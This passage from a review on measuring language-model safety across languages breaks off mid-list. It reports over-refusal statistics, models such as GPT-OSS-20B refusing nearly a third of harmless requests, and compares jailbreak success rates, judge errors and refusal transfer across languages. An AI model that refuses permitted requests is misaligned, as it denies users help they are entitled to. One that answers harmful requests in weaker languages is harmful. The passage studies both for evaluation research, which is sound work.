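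Neuwinger and colleagues also compared local and generic terms while keeping the rest of the wording the same. Both kinds drew harmful answers about equally often, but of the requests that drew a harmful answer with at least one kind, only 40–45% did so with both. They conclude that localized tests find failures that translated tests miss. However, swapping one generic term for another can also change the outcome, so the low overlap is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In the training part's held-out test, scoring only one set of terms per template missed about half of the templates that could draw a harmful answer. Measuring the overlap between two sets of generic terms would show how much of the difference is due to local content.

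### Harmless controls and the human check

Over-refusal can be severe outside English. Mustafa and Wu describe filters that block statistically unusual text, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. The filters stopped 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries.

The most useful harmless controls closely resemble the harmful requests. ROK-FORTRESS pairs each harmful request with an innocent one on a similar topic. MSafeTemp uses the same template for both and fills the control's slots with harmless terms. Such controls are hard to produce, and the judge accepted only 52% of the candidates in the training part and 61% in the HarmBench part. Some accepted controls have a legitimate purpose, but a full answer would still expose harmful details. Neuwinger and colleagues exclude these when they measure over-refusal, because refusing them would not clearly be wrong.

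Safety professionals who were native or fluent speakers then checked samples. In 15 sessions covering 11 languages, the raters gave 600 judgments, half on requests labelled harmful and half on requests labelled benign.

| Label supplied | Rater agreed | Rater disagreed | Unsure | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 91.0% | 3.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Benign | 65.3% | 19.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |

Raters often thought that a softened or fictional version of a harmful request was still harmful. A model that refused those requests would get a worse over-refusal score even though the raters also considered them harmful. The measured over-refusal rates may therefore be too high, as Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge.

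Raters agreed with 79 of 80 labels in English and 79 of 80 in German, but with only 311 of 440 (71%) across the other nine languages. One French rater skipped 17 labels, which accounts for a small part of the difference. Chinese was the only non-European language in the check, so raters did not check the labels in Yoruba, Amharic or Bengali, where automatic checks are probably least reliable. Raters scored the wording 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness on average, but only 3.38 in Greek and 3.64 in French.

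### Reading agreement statistics

Two raters who mostly choose the same label will often agree by chance, so researchers usually report a statistic that allows for this. Cohen's kappa is the most common one for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label.

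The two English raters in the MSafeTemp check agreed on 39 of 40 items (97.5%), yet their kappa was 0. One rater endorsed all 40 labels and the other endorsed 39, so the agreement expected by chance was also 97.5%. The two Ukrainian raters also had a kappa of 0, but they agreed on only 27 of 40 items, which is consistent with one rater endorsing every label and the other rejecting or doubting about a third. Raw agreement needs to be reported alongside kappa because kappa was the same for near-unanimity in English and substantial disagreement in Ukrainian.

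Ning and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that can handle more than two raters. Four language models rated the severity of each entry, then people reviewed and revised the ratings. Agreement among annotators was 0.77. On 500 entries, agreement between these combined labels and labels made only by people was 0.89, which is high. Neither figure shows whether agreement was equally good in all 12 languages.

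### Collecting and judging the answers

The form of the question determines what a test measures. LinguaSafe includes multiple-choice questions in which the model must pick out harmful content, and ordinary requests that it can answer or refuse. A model may recognise harmful content in the first task and still answer harmful requests in the second.

Test builders also have to decide whether to test the model alone or the finished product. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing both. Products often add classifiers that screen requests and answers, so a failure in Thai might come from either the model or a classifier. To find out whether the model's refusals transferred, builders have to test it without the classifiers.

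A yes-or-no verdict on each answer is enough to calculate an attack success rate (ASR), but it doesn't distinguish a vague hint from a detailed plan. Lee and colleagues use up to seven yes-or-no questions about each answer, weighted from 1 to 3 by how dangerous the information is. A panel of judge models decides each question by majority vote. The score is the total weight of the "yes" answers divided by the total weight of all the questions, and a safe refusal scores zero. For example, if three questions have weights 1, 2 and 3 and only the last gets a "yes", the answer scores 3/6, or 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

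In early versions of MSafeTemp, the judge model sometimes produced reasoning that a request was harmful and then returned the opposite verdict. Neuwinger and colleagues now ask it for a separate decision on each criterion and combine the decisions with ordinary code. They also dropped an automatic grammar check after an audit in German showed that most of the errors it flagged were not real errors. Such problems are probably no rarer in Yoruba, which has much less text available for training than German.

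### When the judge is weaker outside English

Errors in judging can create a language gap where none exists. The measured ASR depends on the true rate of harmful answers, the share of them that the judge catches, and the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags:

measured ASR = (true ASR × share caught) + ((1 − true ASR) × share wrongly flagged)

Suppose a model's true attack success rate (ASR) is 20% in every language. In English, the judge catches 95% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, so the measured ASR is 20.6%. If the judge caught only 60% of the harmful answers in Telugu, the measured ASR would be 13.6% and the model would look safer there. If it still caught 95% but wrongly flagged 15% of the safe answers, the measured ASR would be 31% and the model would look more dangerous. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to validate a judge, and researchers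 need both error rates in each language, measured on answers that competent speakers have labelled.

The errors can be large. Mustafa and Wu cite a Singaporean test of WildGuard, an English-only classifier for harmful content. Its F1 score was 78.89% on Singlish, the local English-based creole, but 2.32% on Tamil. F1 combines the share of harmful items a classifier finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The weak agreement that *TukaBench* found for a judge model in Amharic also suggests large errors.

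Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint testing exercise with public bodies from the European Union and seven other countries, including Japan, Kenya and France. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards in five harm categories. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Judge models' verdicts differed materially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Training text is plentiful in Japanese, so having a lot of it doesn't guarantee a reliable judge. Other researchers can't use the Forum's summary to correct their own results because it doesn't give the size or direction of the errors.

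Adding judge models helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o grade answers to MultiJail and another test, then repeated the grading with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. The three judges ranked the training methods consistently. Their agreement supports comparisons between methods, but all three could still misjudge Swahili answers in the same way, which would make comparisons between Swahili and English inaccurate.

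MSafeTemp has a related weakness, because the judge that approves its requests and the judge that grades the models' answers both belong to OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. If that family fails to recognise a local harm, the pipeline may discard the request before any model answers it. Neuwinger and colleagues regraded 5,000 answers with two judges from another family, and their main results kept the same direction. This checks the grading, but it can't recover requests that the pipeline had already rejected.

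### Size and coverage

The main test sets differ greatly in size, and the number of entries can be misleading.

| Test set | Languages | Size | Origin of the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | 315 per language | Translated from English |
| XSafety | 10 | 2,800 per language | Translated from English |
| Aya red-teaming set | 8 | About 8,000 in total | Written by people, with attention to local culture |
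| LinguaSafe | 12 | About 45,000 in total | Native, translated and localized |
| MSafeTemp, HarmBench part | 60 | 216,486 in total | Generated from 200 English requests |

Ning and colleagues describe both MultiJail and XSafety as machine-translated. This is at least incomplete for MultiJail, because Deng and colleagues also reported results with human translations. Mustafa and Wu say MultiJail had some native-speaker review. MultiJail does not measure how often models refuse harmless requests.

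MSafeTemp is the largest set in the table but has the fewest original requests. Its roughly 2,900 generic harmful variants per language all come from the same 200 requests. For a measured ASR of 10%, the margin of error would be about 1 percentage point with 2,900 independent requests and about 4 points with 200. Variants of the same request are neither fully independent nor identical, so the real margin is somewhere in between. The variants are useful for testing whether a model still refuses after small changes to a request, but they add little to the range of harms covered.

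LinguaSafe covers more varied material, but it classes only two of its 12 languages, Malay and Bengali, as low-resource, based on each language's share of a large web archive. MultiJail has three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). According to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10–20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Forum also writes that developers rarely do safety training outside English, and then only in a few high-resource languages. The Forum is the developers' own industry body, so its account is useful evidence about training data that companies keep private, although its brief gives no company's figures.

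The Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers. Developers would thoroughly test a small group, chosen for its number of speakers, likely attackers, and variety of scripts and language families. They would give a second group basic coverage and set a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. The Forum wants broader coverage for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use any language, even one with few speakers. For ordinary use, low-resource languages would still be tested least thoroughly.

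Adding languages would leave other gaps. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, 18 do not account for dialects or for switching between languages within a conversation, as many people in India and Singapore do every day. Seven do not assess over-refusal, and only five measure it systematically. Only one reports validation in a working product. These counts depend on judgment, since two raters agreed on only 51% of the items they both scored (kappa = 0.43). Mustafa and Wu later resolved the disagreements and refined their definitions, but small differences between benchmarks still mean little.

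Low-resource languages are the main focus of only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks, compared with nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks in the same review. One of those ten, BharatBench, employed linguists in 22 Indian languages. No one has attempted a safety benchmark for those languages on that scale. It is evidently possible to gather native material in many languages, but it is harder when the content is harmful. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding.

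## What a difference between languages does and does not show

Suppose that 5% of a model's answers to harmful requests are judged harmful in English and 15% in Swahili. This gap has several possible explanations. The obvious one is that the refusals learned in English carried over to Swahili only in part. The model may also refuse more requests of all kinds in English, including harmless ones. The translation may have changed the requests, or the judge may be grading Swahili answers badly. Some of these problems can also hide a real gap.

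| Cause | Effect on the measured ASR in a language | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak refusal | Raises it | Several attempts at each request in both languages |
| Failure to understand | Usually lowers it | A separate label for confused answers |
| Mistranslation | Raises or lowers it | Ratings of each request by native speakers |
| Cultural mismatch | Raises or lowers it | Native speakers' comments on well-translated requests |
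| Judge error | Raises or lowers it | The judge's two error rates in that language |
| Blanket refusal | Lowers it | Closely matched harmless requests |

Even weak refusal, the cause that most tests are meant to measure, has borderline cases. An answer can open with a refusal and then give part of the harmful help, so one judge may count it as safe because of the opening and another as unsafe because of the rest. If such answers are more common in Javanese than in English, the measured gap between the two languages depends on how they are scored. Neither the ASR nor the conditional bypass rate distinguishes between the six causes.

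### Confused answers that count as safe

A confused answer contains no harmful help, so a judge with only two labels will often call it safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) shows how many answers this can affect. It reports how Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open-weight Meta model, answered the 315 MultiJail requests in each of ten languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. No English answer was invalid, but of the 311 graded Swahili answers, 88 were safe, 129 unsafe and 94 invalid.

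The ASR in Swahili is 41% if every graded answer counts and 59% if only valid answers do. The 41% figure is closer to a Swahili speaker's chance of getting harmful help, while the 59% figure is closer to how often the model fails to refuse when it gives a usable answer. A two-label judge that treated every invalid answer as safe would report 59% safe answers, although only 28% were both valid and safe. The first judge labeled 94 answers invalid, and a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled 71 invalid.

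A model may refuse a request because it recognises one alarming word, without understanding the sentence. This is harder to detect because the refusal looks the same as an informed one. Testing the model on harmless requests that contain the same word would reveal this, since the model would refuse those too.

*IndicSafe* (2026), a test in 12 South Asian languages, checked whether tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces for a model, could represent the text. Two multilingual tokenizers produced no unknown pieces on a sample of 5,000 prompts. Unreadable script is therefore an unlikely explanation for the differences in safety, but a model can still misinterpret text that its tokenizer represents fully.

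### A statistical model of the causes

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, published in May 2026, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University tried to separate several of these causes with item response theory. Exam designers use this theory to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the language models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one:

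P(safe) = σ( α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)] )

As in the DPO formula, σ is the logistic function.

| Symbol | Meaning | Varies with |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general tendency to answer safely | Model |
| δ | How much safer (positive) or less safe (negative) the model is in this language | Model and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
| γ | How much harder the language makes requests in general, for all models | Language |
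| τ | The extra difficulty of this particular request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero in English. In an invented example, the model has θ = 2, the request has α = 1 and β = 0.5, and δ is also zero in the other language.

| Case | Ability minus difficulty | P(safe) |
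|---|---|---|
| English | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Another language, γ = 0.3 | 2 − (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.2 | 0.77 |
| The same language, γ = 0.3 and τ = 1 | 2 − (0.5 + 0.3 + 1) = 0.2 | 0.55 |

The last probability would also be 0.55 if τ were zero and δ were −1, so one model's answers to one request can't show whether the model is weak in the language or the request is unusually hard in that language. Comparing them with other models' answers to the same request, and with the same model's answers to other requests, can separate the two explanations. If most models do badly on this request in this language, the estimate of τ rises. If this model does badly on most requests in the language while others do not, its estimated δ falls.

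Separating γ from τ takes a further assumption, because raising γ by 1 gives the same predictions as raising τ by 1 for every request in the language. Zhang and colleagues therefore held τ close to zero for the 40 "anchor" requests that behaved most similarly in English and the other languages. For the remaining requests, they used a statistical assumption that pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value.

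The symbols describe where failures occur, and each can reflect several causes. γ for Swahili would rise if translations into Swahili were uniformly clumsy, if models understood Swahili poorly, or if the judge were too strict with Swahili answers. A request that confuses models can have the same τ as one that the translator garbled.

### The test behind the estimates

The researchers sent the 315 MultiJail requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families. They repeated each request ten times, for a total of about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 scored the answers from 1 for full harmful compliance to 5 for a clear refusal. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe. A refusal that leaked useful details scored 3, so it counted as unsafe. GPT-5.2 gave irrelevant or incoherent answers a 0, and the researchers excluded them from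 the analysis. Repeating the requests mattered most in low-resource languages, where models gave mixed answers more often than in English.

The 61 models were 16 base models, each run at up to four randomness settings, so they are less varied than 61 different models would be. Two settings of the same model differed in θ by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for pairs of different models with similar overall ASRs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one setting per model and got very similar rankings.

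Their formula also assumes that one general tendency, θ, describes a model's safety across all kinds of harm. The MultiJail answers fit this assumption well, since models that refused prompts in one category generally refused those in the others. When they repeated the work on XSafety, a larger translated test, the answers only just met their criterion.

The full formula predicted randomly hidden answers better than simpler methods did, and it could also predict answers in a language left out of the estimation. For a model family left out of the estimation, however, a plain table of average safety rates for each request and language predicted better. Good prediction also doesn't establish what τ stands for. If a request is reliably harder in Bengali, the cause could be the wording, the culture or the judge.

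### Models that are least safe in English

English had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Counted by base model, English had the highest rate in 6 of 16, still well above the one or two expected if all ten languages were equally likely to rank highest. GPT models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

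The Grok difference is large. Averaged over its configurations, the ASR was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and in the versions that answer without a separate reasoning step, it was 35.4% and 18.8%. The DeepSeek result is much weaker evidence because it comes from one base model with an overall ASR of about 3%, which makes it hard to rank ten languages meaningfully.

Grok could have looked safer outside English because it misunderstood the language, so Zhang and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to flag answers that showed such confusion. It flagged 2.2% of answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined, and about 4% in Javanese alone. It also flagged 0.6% of English answers, which suggests that some flags were false alarms. Removing the flagged answers changed each language's attack success rate by less than one percentage point, and the English rate remained 6 to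 10 points above the rates for the three low-resource languages.

The low rate in the audit is good evidence against obvious confusion in Grok. But the audit counted every refusal as genuine, so it would have missed those triggered by a single word. It also covered only one family in full, the one where the researchers saw signs of possible confusion. The Swahili answers from Llama-3-8B show that we cannot assume the same low rate for smaller or older models.

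Another possible explanation is that people wrote the MultiJail requests in English, where their wording may work best. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the same requests affected model families differently, and partly because they saw the reversal again on XSafety, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. But people wrote the XSafety requests in English too, so the second result does not test this explanation. On XSafety, eight fewer Grok configurations showed the reversal and eight GPT configurations showed it for the first time, so whether a given model is less safe in English depends partly on the requests.

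The researchers did not look inside the models and do not explain the mechanism, but they suggest that companies may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently, which would fit the pattern by model family. The reversal rules out a simple rule that safety falls with a language's share of the training text. It is not evidence of successful transfer, because nobody tested these models before their safety training.

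### Requests that changed in translation

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ. Zhang and colleagues scored each translation with four automatic measures, and within each language the scores' correlation with τ was around −0.10, which squares to 0.01. Native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali requests correlated even more weakly with τ.

This makes translation errors a poor general explanation for why some requests are harder than others in the same language. It leaves open how much translation affects the differences between whole languages, because translations that are equally clumsy throughout would raise γ instead. Nobody with native knowledge of Swahili or Javanese rated the translations. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 34% of non-anchor requests in Swahili and 44% in Javanese were harder than in English, compared with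 17–27% in the other seven languages.

Translation can also severely distort individual requests even if its average effect is 1%. Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, so about 11% had some defect. The 50 requests with the most extreme τ included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance.

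In Chinese, for example, a request about drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it. Models answered safely in 91% of attempts, but that is hardly evidence that they refuse this kind of harmful request in Chinese. In Bengali, a car-theft request became a question about heating a car, and models answered safely in only 43% of attempts. They may have inferred the theft from the rest of the sentence, or the judge may have marked harmless answers as harmful. Mistranslation probably doesn't fully explain the results for this request, because its τ was also above 5 in six other languages. The slang in the English original may signal theft unusually strongly, which would make English the exception.

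Cultural mismatch is harder to establish because it can occur even when the translation is perfect. Native speakers examined 30 requests that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and judged that 12 had a cultural or conceptual gap. One asked for a politician's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. A Bengali speaker would understand the words, but a model's training data may include few Bengali texts that treat the number as private. Five of the 12 requests seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone in the other language. These counts would be more informative with a comparison group, because many ordinary MultiJail requests mention American people and institutions, and a similar share of requests with low τ might also have a cultural gap. Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a plausible but unconfirmed contributor.

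### How far the judge can move the result

Two of the researchers checked GPT-5.2's labels on 300 answers, 30 per language, with native speakers helping in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. The average kappa was 0.96 in English, 0.73 in Bengali and 0.74 in Javanese. It was 1.00 in Swahili, but they read those answers through Google Translate. With only 30 answers per language, one or two different labels can change kappa a lot, so these figures are too rough to rank GPT-5.2's accuracy by language.

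Replacing the judge had a clearer effect. On the same answers from one GPT-4o-mini configuration, the ASR was 6.6% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 9.7% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This 3-point difference is as large as some of the reported gaps between languages. It cancels out of a comparison between languages only if the gap between the judges is the same in each language.

Many studies provide too little evidence to tell whether that holds. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists some that never compared the judge's grades with human grades, and one that graded Arabic answers with a method validated only in English. Others report agreement pooled over languages, which can hide poor grading in one of them. *IndicSafe*, for instance, reports a kappa of about 0.64 across its 12 languages. *TukaBench* reports languages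 separately, and its judge and human labels agreed less than 60% of the time in Yoruba and Igbo.

### Fewer harmful answers or more refusals of everything

MultiJail has no harmless requests for comparison, so the Stanford data can't show whether Grok recognises harm better in Bengali or is merely more reluctant to answer. The researchers read 300 pairs of requests and answers from models with the reversal and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in low-resource languages, a pattern that fits either explanation. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 requests as benign or open to a benign reading, and a model that refuses those is still scored as safe.

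MSafeTemp includes harmless controls. Neuwinger and colleagues used its HarmBench part to test open models in 60 languages. The table gives their results for Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, Qwen from Alibaba, and models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. "English templates" are English requests rewritten in the same way as the translated ones.

| Model | ASR, original English | ASR, English templates | ASR, translated templates | Over-refusal |
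|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Olmo's increase is about the same whichever English figure is the baseline. Llama's fall from 13.0% to 5.3% combines the effects of rewriting and translation, while its fall from the English templates to the translations is from 8.0% to 5.3%. On MSafeTemp's other test, which uses 500 WildGuardMix requests, Llama's ASR was 6.7% on the originals, 11.9% on the English templates and 5.6% in translation. Llama was less safe in English on both tests, but the difference ranges from about 1 to 8 points depending on the requests and the baseline. Gemma's ASR fell in translation on HarmBench but rose on the WildGuardMix requests, from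 1.6% on the English templates to 3.2% in translation.

GPT-OSS-20B has almost no language gap, but it refused nearly a third of the harmless requests, so its low ASR is weak evidence that it recognises harm equally well in every language. The judge was also a GPT-OSS model, and judges can favour models from their own family. Qwen had a very low ASR on translated HarmBench requests without refusing as many harmless ones, although it still refused 17.0% of the harmless requests in WildGuardMix.

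Averages over 59 translated languages hide even larger shifts in how readily a model refuses.

| Model and language | ASR, templates | Over-refusal | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo, English | 0.2% | 11.7% | 88.1 points |
| Olmo, French | 2.4% | 11.3% | 86.3 points |
| Olmo, Greek | 24.4% | 1.3% | 74.3 points |
| Llama, English | 8.0% | 0.7% | 91.3 points |
| Llama, Dutch | 0.4% | 27.8% | 71.8 points |
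| Llama, Yoruba | 16.0% | 0.3% | 83.7 points |

Separation here is 100 minus the sum of the ASR and the over-refusal rate, so it is high only if a model avoids harmful answers and also answers harmless requests. Llama was less willing to answer in Dutch than in English, and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Its ASR alone makes it look far safer in Dutch, but it refused 27.8% of the harmless Dutch requests and only 0.7% of the harmless English ones, and its separation was almost 20 points lower in Dutch.

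Olmo shifts the other way, refusing often in English and much less in Greek. Part of its increase in harmful answers therefore comes from a general drop in refusals. But the separation also falls by 14 points, so the general drop in refusals alone does not explain the increase.

The separation score treats refusing a harmless request as no better than giving a harmful answer, which few people would accept for requests about weapons. The score also depends on which requests were labeled harmless, and human raters agreed with only about two thirds of those labels. Doubtful labels are unlikely to explain Llama's Dutch result, because Olmo, Gemma and Qwen each refused fewer than 4% of the same kind of Dutch requests.

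Llama's average is also misleading. On average, its ASR was lower in translation than in English, but it was higher in 15 of the 59 languages, including Japanese, Korean and Turkish as well as Yoruba and Hausa. Adding more languages with below-average ASR, like Dutch, would lower the average without making the model safer for Yoruba speakers.

### Comparisons that the evidence can support

A comparison of one model in two languages can support a claim about that model on those requests if the requests are prepared the same way in both languages and each ASR is reported with the over-refusal rate and the share of confused answers. The direction of a large gap is usually more reliable than its size. When Neuwinger and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B regrade a sample of answers from smaller models, its harmfulness labels agreed only moderately with the original judge's (kappa = 0.46). Llama's labels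 still gave higher ASRs in translation in all three cases where the original judge's had. The gaps were 4.1 to 5.7 points under the original judge and 3.5 to 10.5 points under Llama.

Comparing two models in the same language avoids some of the problems of comparing across languages, because both models receive the same translations and cultural references. If Olmo gives more harmful answers than Qwen to the same Greek requests, a defect in the Greek text is unlikely to be the reason. The models may still differ in how well they understand Greek, and a judge may score one of them more leniently. The claim that one model is safer in Greek than another is in Yoruba has much less support, because the model, the text and the judge's accuracy all differ.

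Measuring transfer requires comparing the ASR before and after training. The translated requests and their cultural references stay the same, so they cannot by themselves change the ASR. Judge errors, however, do not fully cancel in this comparison. The invented judge described earlier catches 95% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones in English and 15% in Telugu. If English training lowers the true ASR from 20% to 5% in both languages, transfer is exactly 1.

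| | Measured ASR before | Measured ASR after | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.6% | 6.7% | 68% |
| Telugu | 31.0% | 19.0% | 39% |

Measured transfer would be 0.39 / 0.68, or about 0.57, even though the training worked equally well in both languages. A judge that only misses harmful answers distorts this ratio less, because it shrinks the rates before and after training by the same proportion. To measure transfer, researchers therefore most need to know how often the judge flags safe answers in each language. They also need to measure over-refusal, because otherwise a model that became as reluctant to answer as Llama is in Dutch would appear to show excellent transfer.

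## Training experiments that use only English safety labels

### Why released models cannot settle the question

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a released chatbot learned its refusals from English labels alone. In their review of safety publications, Yong and colleagues also looked at top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 models whose developers had published a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model). The other developers may have trained only on English safety data, or they may have used other languages without reporting it.

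Comparing a model before and after safety training cannot establish transfer from English unless the languages of the safety data are known. Meta released Llama 2 as both a pretrained model and a chat model. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan et al., 2024) measured the share of relevant answers that were harmful in five low-resource languages, and found 80.4% for the pretrained model and 57.0% for the chat model. The drop looks like transfer from English, but Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered.

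In a controlled experiment, the researchers choose the labels themselves. Every run starts from the same model, preferably one with no earlier safety training, and uses the same training method, test requests and judge. The researchers also need a run with labels in the target languages. Without it, a poor result in Igbo could mean either that refusal does not transfer from English or that the model cannot learn to refuse in Igbo at all. The amount of data is harder to hold fixed. If a ten-language run has as many examples per language as the English run, it has ten times as much data, but if the totals match, it has only a tenth as much English.

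The comparison run gives a second measure besides transfer, the recovered share. This is the reduction in harmful answers from English-only labels, divided by the reduction from labels that include the target languages. A value of 1 means that English-only labels reduce harmful answers in those languages as much as the multilingual labels do.

### Refusal training on a plain pretrained model

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama 2 7B model on safety examples from HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data, either in English alone or in machine translations covering ten languages. They then sent the fine-tuned models translated harmful requests, translated the answers back into English and had GPT-4 grade them as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. They excluded irrelevant answers when calculating the harmful rate.

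| Languages tested | Before training | English labels | Labels in ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86% | 43% | 52% |
| Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese, French (mean) | 75.3% | 71.3% | 58.8% |
| Mongolian, Kamba, Igbo, Hausa, Urdu (mean) | 80.4% | 81.6% | 70.6% |

Training on English-only labels halved the harmful rate in English and hardly changed it elsewhere. Transfer was about 0.11 for the four other high-resource languages and slightly negative for the five low-resource ones. The recovered share for the four was about 0.24. The published high-resource average makes transfer look stronger because it includes English, which accounts for nearly three quarters of the fall from 77.4% to 65.6%. In French, the harmful rate rose from 70% to 76%.

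Reinforcement learning on the English data lowered the rate less in English, to 60%, but transferred slightly better to the other high-resource languages, at about 0.22.

Low-resource languages gained little even from their own labels. After training on Kamba alone, the harmful rate in Kamba was 75%, compared with 74% before. A reward model trained on all ten languages was 49.4% accurate at telling better answers from worse ones in the low-resource languages, no better than guessing. The model did not learn to refuse in Kamba from Kamba labels either, so the Kamba result is poor evidence about transfer.

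Shen and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of pretraining text, but their evidence is weak. They repeated the multilingual training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, and its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages. The extra pretraining therefore did not narrow the gap between the two groups.

The harmful rate covers only relevant answers, which the plain Llama 2 gave to just 26% of the English requests and the English-trained version to 45%. Multiplying those shares by the harmful rates gives harmful answers to 22% of all English requests before training and 19% afterwards. Most of the improvement came from irrelevant answers turning into refusals. The model did learn to refuse, but it followed instructions so poorly that its results may understate how much safety behavior a more capable model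 would carry over to other languages.

### Toxic text and borrowed reward models

A few months later, Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, reported much stronger transfer for a different kind of safety training, intended to make models produce less abusive text. They used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation marked as better than a toxic one. They tested the models on about 1,000 prompts likely to provoke toxic text, in 17 languages, and sampled 25 short continuations of each. They scored the toxicity with Perspective, an automatic classifier.

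For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the languages. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in the larger models to their training method, which adjusted less than 2% of those models' parameters. The generated text also became somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure.

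Among the 17 languages, mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. As the shared-meaning argument predicts, the improvement correlated strongly (r = 0.73) with how accurately the researchers could match sentences to their English translations by comparing mGPT's internal representations. Because the test relied on Perspective, it covered only languages with at least a moderate amount of text, so the result does not extend to languages like Igbo or Kamba.

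In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on preference judgments in one language and used it to score answers in another. They used the scores either to guide reinforcement learning or to pick the best of several answers. They tested this on summaries in six languages and dialogue in three, and in the best cases human judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's more than 70% of the time. English was generally a good source language. A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language, perhaps because its quirks were harder for the language model to exploit.

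These results show that preference judgments can be useful across languages, but the method gives the model more help than English-only DPO does. Wu and colleagues' models wrote answers in the target language, and the reward model scored those answers directly. In most of the experiments, the models had also learned the task from examples in the target language. Wu and colleagues did not study refusal, and they covered only relatively high-resource languages. Shen and colleagues' experiment is discouraging for safety in low-resource languages, because their reward model did no better than guessing in those languages even with translated training data.

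### Whether toxicity and refusal differ as targets

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings of limited transfer for refusal, and suggest that transfer may depend on the task. A plausible reason is that avoiding toxicity is simpler than refusing. Toxic continuations are recognisably abusive, and a model can avoid them by writing almost anything else, including something irrelevant. To refuse properly, it has to work out what the user wants, recognise that helping would be harmful and produce a particular kind of answer. A polite, detailed answer about how to commit fraud could pass a toxicity test even though refusal training is supposed to prevent it.

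The two experiments also differ in other ways. Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning trained the model to imitate good answers, whereas DPO also pushes it away from bad ones. The experiments also used different models and amounts of training data. The choice of languages is a less likely explanation, because both studies included Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French. To find out whether the target matters, researchers would have to train for refusal with DPO and then test for both refusal and toxicity.

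### How the RefusEU experiment works

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, did this with RefusEU, a dataset of refusal examples in 12 European languages. They class English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. All six of the latter have far more text than Kamba. The researchers built the dataset in four steps:

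1. A language model writes harmful questions in each language, using the same 14 harm categories and ten writing styles.
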